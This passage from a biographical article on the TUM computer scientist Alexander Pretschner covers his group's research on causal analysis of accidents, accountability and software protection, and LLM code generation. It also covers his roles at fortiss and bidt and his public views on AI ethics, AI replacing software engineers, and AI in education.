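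| | $T$ | $P$ | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tracking works | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tracking works, $B$ stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning works | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If tracking had worked, the planning failure would have brought the drone down instead, so the everyday test does not identify the tracking failure as the cause. But the planning failure did not bring the drone down, so the definition allows $B$ to stay at 0. With tracking working and $B$ at 0, the drone stays in the air, so the tracking failure is an actual cause. The planning failure was not a cause, because if planning had worked, the drone would still have come down whatever else one held fixed.

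The answer depends on the middle equation, which came from people who knew how drones work. They gave tracking priority because it is closer to the drone's physical movements. If the model included only the rule that either failure brings the drone down ($C = T \vee P$), the two failures together would be the cause under the definition. Nobody knew the true cause of the incidents in the logs, so the case shows that the program reasons correctly from a model, but not whether the model was right.

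The same issue arises in a larger case, the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002. Ibrahim and colleagues adapted an existing diagram with 95 factors and found a cause made up of 14 of them, most of which had contributed to the air traffic controller's late intervention. This matches the immediate cause in the official German investigation. But the team had built the model so that a failure by air traffic control takes priority over a failure of the aircraft's own collision warning system, which makes the agreement less surprising. The program needs less than six seconds for models with 8,000 variables, so computing the answer is now easier than building a model that people can agree on.

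### Who is accountable, and to whom

Once the cause of an accident is known, someone must still work out who is accountable for it. Severin Kacianka, who also worked on an ethics project with Pretschner and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, found that many researchers called their systems accountable without defining the word. His dissertation, *Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kacianka, 2022), starts from the word's political meaning, which is limiting officials' power by making them justify what they do. He treats power as the ability to influence events, so a causal model can show who has it. If no chain of causes leads from a person to an accident, that person had no power over it and cannot be accountable for it.

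Kacianka turns each of several definitions of accountability into a pattern that engineers can look for in a model of their system. If the pattern is missing, they know what to change. Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) presented the method in *Designing Accountable Systems*, with an autonomous car as a small example.

Kacianka's dissertation analyzes a fatal accident with one of Uber's autonomous cars and shows that the car's design can be read in three ways. The person on board may be able to take over the controls directly, may only be able to influence the car through its software, or may have no influence at all. Blaming that person makes sense under the first reading but not under the last, so engineers need to settle which reading applies when they design the car.

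Valentin Zieglmeier worked on accountability in the workplace. Employers increasingly use software to analyse data about their staff, a practice called people analytics. Inverse transparency lets employees see who uses their data and how, which resembles the group's later approach to usage control. Zieglmeier and Pretschner published *Rethinking People Analytics With Inverse Transparency by Design* in 2023. Other papers from the project cover logging software and storing the logs on a blockchain. The protection is limited because an employee who discovers misuse still needs a way to challenge the employer.

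### Protected software, malware and language models

Logs and monitors are of little use if people can tamper with them, and vulnerability to tampering was already the weak point of usage control. Pretschner's group therefore studied programs that detect changes to their own code, and obfuscation, which makes a program hard to understand without changing what it does. Sebastian Banescu's 2017 dissertation on obfuscation won a prize from CAST, a German IT security association. According to TUM's *Research* page, an attacker with enough motivation and money will always get through, but special hardware is not fully secure either and costs too much to put into every connected device.

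Banescu and Pretschner also worked with Aleieldin Salem on recognising malicious Android apps. A program that learns to do this needs examples with reliable labels, so the three developed a way to derive them from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many virus scanners.

More recently, the group has turned to language models. TUM lists 2025 papers on using them to reorganise code and on how to evaluate them for security analysis. The student and postdoc awards on Pretschner's page include a Senior Area Chairs' highlight for Derui Zhu at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

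Pretschner also co-wrote *Leveraging LLMs for Multi-File DSL Code Generation* (Chand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study with BMW Financial Services. The company's developers write in a small in-house language, and a generator turns this code into ordinary program code for several regional markets. A single request, such as adding one attribute, can require matching changes in several files, which developers make one file at a time. In the new process, a developer describes the change in plain words and a language model produces the complete set of files. To fit within the amount of text a model can process at once, the team put the whole folder into a single document that lists each file's path and contents.

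A small error in these files can stop the generator from working, so some of the model's mistakes are obvious immediately. But the generator may also accept a file that doesn't do what the developer wanted.

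## Leading fortiss and bidt, and public statements on AI

Pretschner's group at TUM often works with companies, as it did with IVU and BMW. Since 2016 he has also helped lead fortiss, whose main purpose is to work with companies. For seven years he chaired the board of bidt, where researchers from many disciplines study how digital technology changes society. His best-documented public statements on AI date from that period.

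### fortiss

fortiss does applied research on software, artificial intelligence and the internet of things, meaning devices and machines that exchange data over a network. Its partners are companies, trade associations and public authorities, and it pays particular attention to small and medium-sized firms. Legally it is a non-profit limited company. The state of Bavaria funds it and owns it together with the Fraunhofer Society, which also runs the institute in Kaiserslautern where Pretschner used to work. Bavaria holds the majority, according to Bayern Innovativ, a Bavarian organisation that promotes innovation. fortiss is also an affiliated institute of TUM, and its researchers help with teaching there.

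According to the fortiss brochure *Vorsprung durch Software* ("Ahead through software", 2024), the institute had carried out more than 350 research projects in the previous decade. It had ten specialist fields, including automated software testing, and five laboratories in Munich where companies without a research department could try out prototypes in areas such as robotics and energy.

fortiss' *Contact for press inquiries* lists press coverage of projects including an app for claiming child benefit (2019), software that detects signs of diabetes in pictures of the retina (2021) and a new centre for AI in smaller firms in the Bavarian town of Weiherhammer (2024). In 2020, fortiss and DKE, the German standards body for electrical engineering, developed what they described as the world's first safety standard for AI-based systems.

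Pretschner became scientific director of fortiss in 2016 and spokesperson in 2019, according to TUM and fortiss' *Profile Scientific Directorate*. His predecessor as spokesperson, the TUM professor Helmut Krcmar, stayed on in 2019 as the other member of the two-person scientific board, fortiss announced in *New research fellows appointed*. By 2024 Pretschner was the only scientific director listed in the brochure. According to fortiss, he ran the institute with Holger Pfeifer, a computer scientist who became managing director in 2023. fortiss' *Institute management and research fellows* also lists Thomas Vallon as administrative director.

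Pretschner appears to have remained chairman of fortiss's scientific directorate in 2026. bidt's profile of him, updated after he gave up the chair at bidt, still lists him in that role.

The 2019 announcement also introduced three new research fellows, outside scientists who take part in the institute's work and help turn it into products. One was Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg who works on machine learning and ways to explain its results to people. At fortiss she joined a project on robust AI and a research centre the institute had set up with IBM. She was still a fellow in late 2025, as was Manfred Broy, Pretschner's doctoral advisor.

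### bidt

bidt is an institute at the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities. It supports joint projects by researchers at different Bavarian universities and also has researchers of its own. bidt traces its history back to the Munich Center for Internet Research, which opened in 2015, and credits Pretschner with a decisive part in the development of both. TUM and fortiss describe him as bidt's founding director since 2018, while bidt dates its own founding to 2019. He may simply have started the job before the institute existed.

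He chaired bidt's board of directors from 2019 to 31 March 2026, and an older bidt profile also lists him as chairman of a separate executive committee. Sabine Pfeiffer succeeded him as chair of the board on 1 April 2026, and Pretschner remains a member. In July 2026, a TUM page still listed him as speaker of the board.

Pfeiffer is a sociologist of work at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. She had been on the board since 2023 and leads two bidt projects on digital work, collaboration and acceptance of technology. In bidt's *Five questions for Sabine Pfeiffer, Chair of the Board of Directors*, she discusses why AI cannot replace human judgement, a view close to Pretschner's. The institute also reorganised its management around this time. Stephan Jäger took over the administration in January 2026, and Angela Graf (research) and Nicole Wloka (policy, strategy and cooperation) filled two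 new posts.

When he handed over, Pretschner said that bidt did not do research in an "ivory tower", because people in business, politics and civil society help to produce the findings and use them. One of his own projects there, like Pfeiffer's, concerned the workplace. With Thomas Hess, Mena Teebken and others, he studied what leads employees to disclose data about themselves at work. Their papers from 2024 and 2025 deal with employees who continuously share data with AI assistants. This research is close to his group's work on inverse transparency at TUM.

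### Ethics in agile software development

Pretschner led another bidt project, "Ethics in Agile Software Development", with the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin. He explained why in bidt's undated portrait of him, *Research, enlighten, shape*, which is probably from 2019 or 2020, since its photograph shows him at a public discussion of AI in 2019. He said that ethics had played little role in technical subjects and that developers had not thought systematically about whether their work could do harm. He expected more and more large systems to make decisions that affect many people, and thought their builders should have to consider the consequences. His example was software that produces unwanted results because its data contain racial or religious prejudice.

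The project favoured deliberation, in which developers discuss the case in front of them, over the common approach of a code of conduct, which lists principles for the whole profession. A principle such as "treat people fairly" gives little help to a developer working on a program that ranks job applicants, for instance, because there are several ways to measure fairness and they can conflict. Gogoll, Zuber, Pretschner, Nida-Rümelin and colleagues published an article on the subject in 2021, subtitled "from Codes of Conduct to Ethical Deliberation".

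Agile development gives a team regular occasions for such discussions. In each round, the team builds a small part of the program, shows it to the customer, and decides what to do next. A team working on the ranking program could ask at the start of a round whose past hiring decisions the program will learn from. At the end, the team could check which applicants the program had placed at the bottom, and change that part before much else depended on it. A single ethical review at the beginning would miss such problems, because nobody yet knows exactly what the team will build.

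Zuber, Kacianka, Pretschner and Nida-Rümelin edited a book on the method, *Ethische Deliberation für agile Softwareprozesse* ("Ethical deliberation for agile software processes", 2022), whose title also includes the project's short name, EDAP. bidt counts Kacianka and Pretschner's work on accountable systems as part of the same project. That work complements deliberation, which is meant to prevent harm, by dealing with harm that occurs anyway.

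A team may conclude that a product should not go on sale, but management may sell it anyway, and a customer may use a harmless program for something the team never discussed. Pretschner's view that managers, operators and users also bear responsibility implies that deliberation among developers cannot be enough. It is also unclear whether deliberation changes the software. Finding out would require comparing teams that deliberate with teams that don't, much as the BMW study compared ways of testing, but harm is harder to count than errors.

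### Early views on AI

In the same portrait, Pretschner called the debate about AI "rather exaggerated" and said the discussion about robots taking people's jobs seemed "a bit hysterical" to him. According to bidt, he tried to temper both fears that AI would take over the world and excessive expectations of it. He saw AI as one tool among many in software engineering, though a very powerful one.

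He was more interested in technical problems, including the lack of a specification for learned systems and the poor quality of much of the available data. He also thought it wasteful to make a system learn from examples what people already understand well, such as gravity. Engineers therefore needed ways to combine known equations with rules that a system learns from data.

On responsibility, Pretschner said that "ultimately, a human being must always decide whether something is done or not". He held that engineers had a responsibility, but so did company managements, the operators and users of a system, and society as a whole. Nobody approves each use of the brakes in an automated car, so the human decision there can only come earlier, for example when someone decides whether to allow the car on the road. Sharing responsibility among so many people also makes it easier for each of them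 to blame someone else, the problem his group's work on accountability was meant to address.

He also warned against restricting innovation too much, because ruling out many new possibilities for fear of harm would mean losing their benefits too. He preferred to look for a balance case by case. He thought Europeans tended to think first of what could go wrong, and he was confident that society was strong enough to deal with difficulties when they appeared.

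This approach is reasonable for harms that people notice quickly and can put right, but it works less well for permanent ones. An example from Pretschner's own research is leaked data, which no penalty can make secret again. People who worry about an AI takeover have the same objection on a larger scale, because a society that lost control might not get a second attempt. He did not discuss that argument in the portrait.

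### Whether AI will replace software engineers

By 2024, language models could write useful programs. That year Pretschner published a guest article in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a national newspaper, headlined "AI will not replace software engineers!" According to bidt's *FAZ guest article on the role of AI in software development*, he saw great potential in generative AI, for example for writing standard code. But he argued that someone still has to express what the users want, because an AI could only guess this from its training data, and that an engineer would still have to check whether the result was suitable.

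He developed the argument in *Why GenAI Won't Replace Software Engineers* (2025), an online lecture for TU Wien, a technical university in Vienna, on 9 September 2025. In his slides, *Will generative AI replace software engineers?* (2025), he treats a program as a function $f$ that turns inputs into outputs. A specification then has the form

$$f(I) \subseteq O$$

which means that for every input in the set $I$, the program's output must belong to the set $O$ of acceptable outputs. Engineers refine such a statement by splitting the inputs into smaller groups and narrowing the acceptable outputs for each group, until they have something precise enough to program.

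For a login page, for example, let $I_2$ be all attempts with a wrong password and $O_2$ all responses that keep the person out. The specification then requires $f(I_2) \subseteq O_2$, but this does not settle what should happen after the third wrong attempt. The page could lock the account or make the person wait a minute, since both responses are in $O_2$. Locking the account protects better against password guessing, but it also lets a stranger shut out the owner by entering three wrong passwords, so a bank and a local newspaper might well choose differently.

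A large program involves many such choices, for instance between security and speed. Pretschner argued that an AI without further guidance will make the statistically likely choice, usually the standard one. He said that inexperienced developers do the same, whereas experienced engineers recognise what is unusual about their situation. A longer prompt helps, but in most projects people cannot write down everything they want in advance, because they only find out what they want as the system is built and they see parts of it working. Pretschner quoted the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth, who wrote in 1971 that students must learn to revoke earlier decisions, if necessary all the way back to the first.

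Pretschner thought that some people might lose their work to AI, such as a music teacher who had become a website developer and wrote simple programs. He thought AI would probably help electrical engineers who write software, not replace them, because they know their field. He expected the same for trained software engineers.

Pretschner also considered when AI saves effort. Let $C$ be the effort of writing a piece of software and $V$ the effort of checking it, with the subscript AI for the same tasks when an AI writes the first version. His condition amounts to

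$$C_{\mathrm{AI}} + V_{\mathrm{AI}} < C + V$$

where the checking has to continue until the risk of an undetected mistake is acceptable. If a developer needs six hours to write a program and two to check it, and an AI reduces the writing to one hour, the AI is worthwhile as long as the checking takes less than seven hours. That is likely for a simple script and less certain for the brakes of a car. He cited one study in which AI made developers 21% faster and another in which it made them 19% slower, and thought the likely reason was that they worked on very different kinds of software. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and models have become much better at programming since then, so the figures are a poor guide to what AI saves now.

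The claim that an AI can only guess what people want is also weaker than it was. An AI system can ask questions, read a company's documents and build two versions for the customer to try. For the login page, it can explain the drawback of each option and ask which one the owner prefers, as a good engineer would.

Pretschner also argued that machines cannot assume responsibility, however capable they are, and asked whether it was ethical not to know which decisions an AI had made and why. In his view, people who leave these decisions to a machine give up their agency and avoid responsibility, which conflicts with digital humanism, the idea that people should shape digital technology according to human values. This is a good reason to keep a person in charge, but that person need not be a software engineer. A bank manager could choose between two login pages after an AI had explained the difference.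 Pretschner would probably reply that nobody can choose well without understanding both software engineering and the business. The disagreement is then about how far an AI's explanation can replace that understanding, and he conceded that not all human engineers know what they are doing either.

Even if Pretschner is right about experienced engineers, companies may need fewer of them. Beginners are at greater risk because, by his account, they make the same standard choices as an AI. But a company that stops hiring beginners will eventually run short of experienced engineers.

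In 2025 he took the effect of AI on jobs more seriously than in the earlier portrait, and called AI's ability to write code "surprisingly and increasingly powerful". His view of responsibility had hardly changed. He still wanted a human to decide, but he judged case by case and was content to leave simple, low-risk problems to the machine. The lecture was about software development, so it gives little indication of whether he had changed his mind about an AI takeover or regulation.

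### Generative AI in education

Pretschner has been more enthusiastic about generative AI in teaching. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made it easy for students to generate essays, he published a newspaper article with Jan Gogoll and Dirk Heckmann headlined "Endlich neue Prüfungen dank ChatGPT!" ("New exams at last, thanks to ChatGPT!"). He also appeared on stage at the Future Hub, a Munich event run by the conference organiser DLD, alongside Alex Kotran of the education organisation aiEDU and Ronit Levavi Morad of Google Research.

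He also co-founded oneTutor, an AI tutoring company that, according to DLD, "aims to revolutionize education with generative AI". He therefore has a personal interest in the technology's success in education, and he listed the company among his affiliations on the title slide of the 2025 lecture. His argument about checking also applies to tutoring. An experienced engineer can often recognise a wrong answer from an AI, but a student new to a subject usually cannot, so more of the checking falls to the teacher or the company that provides the tutor.
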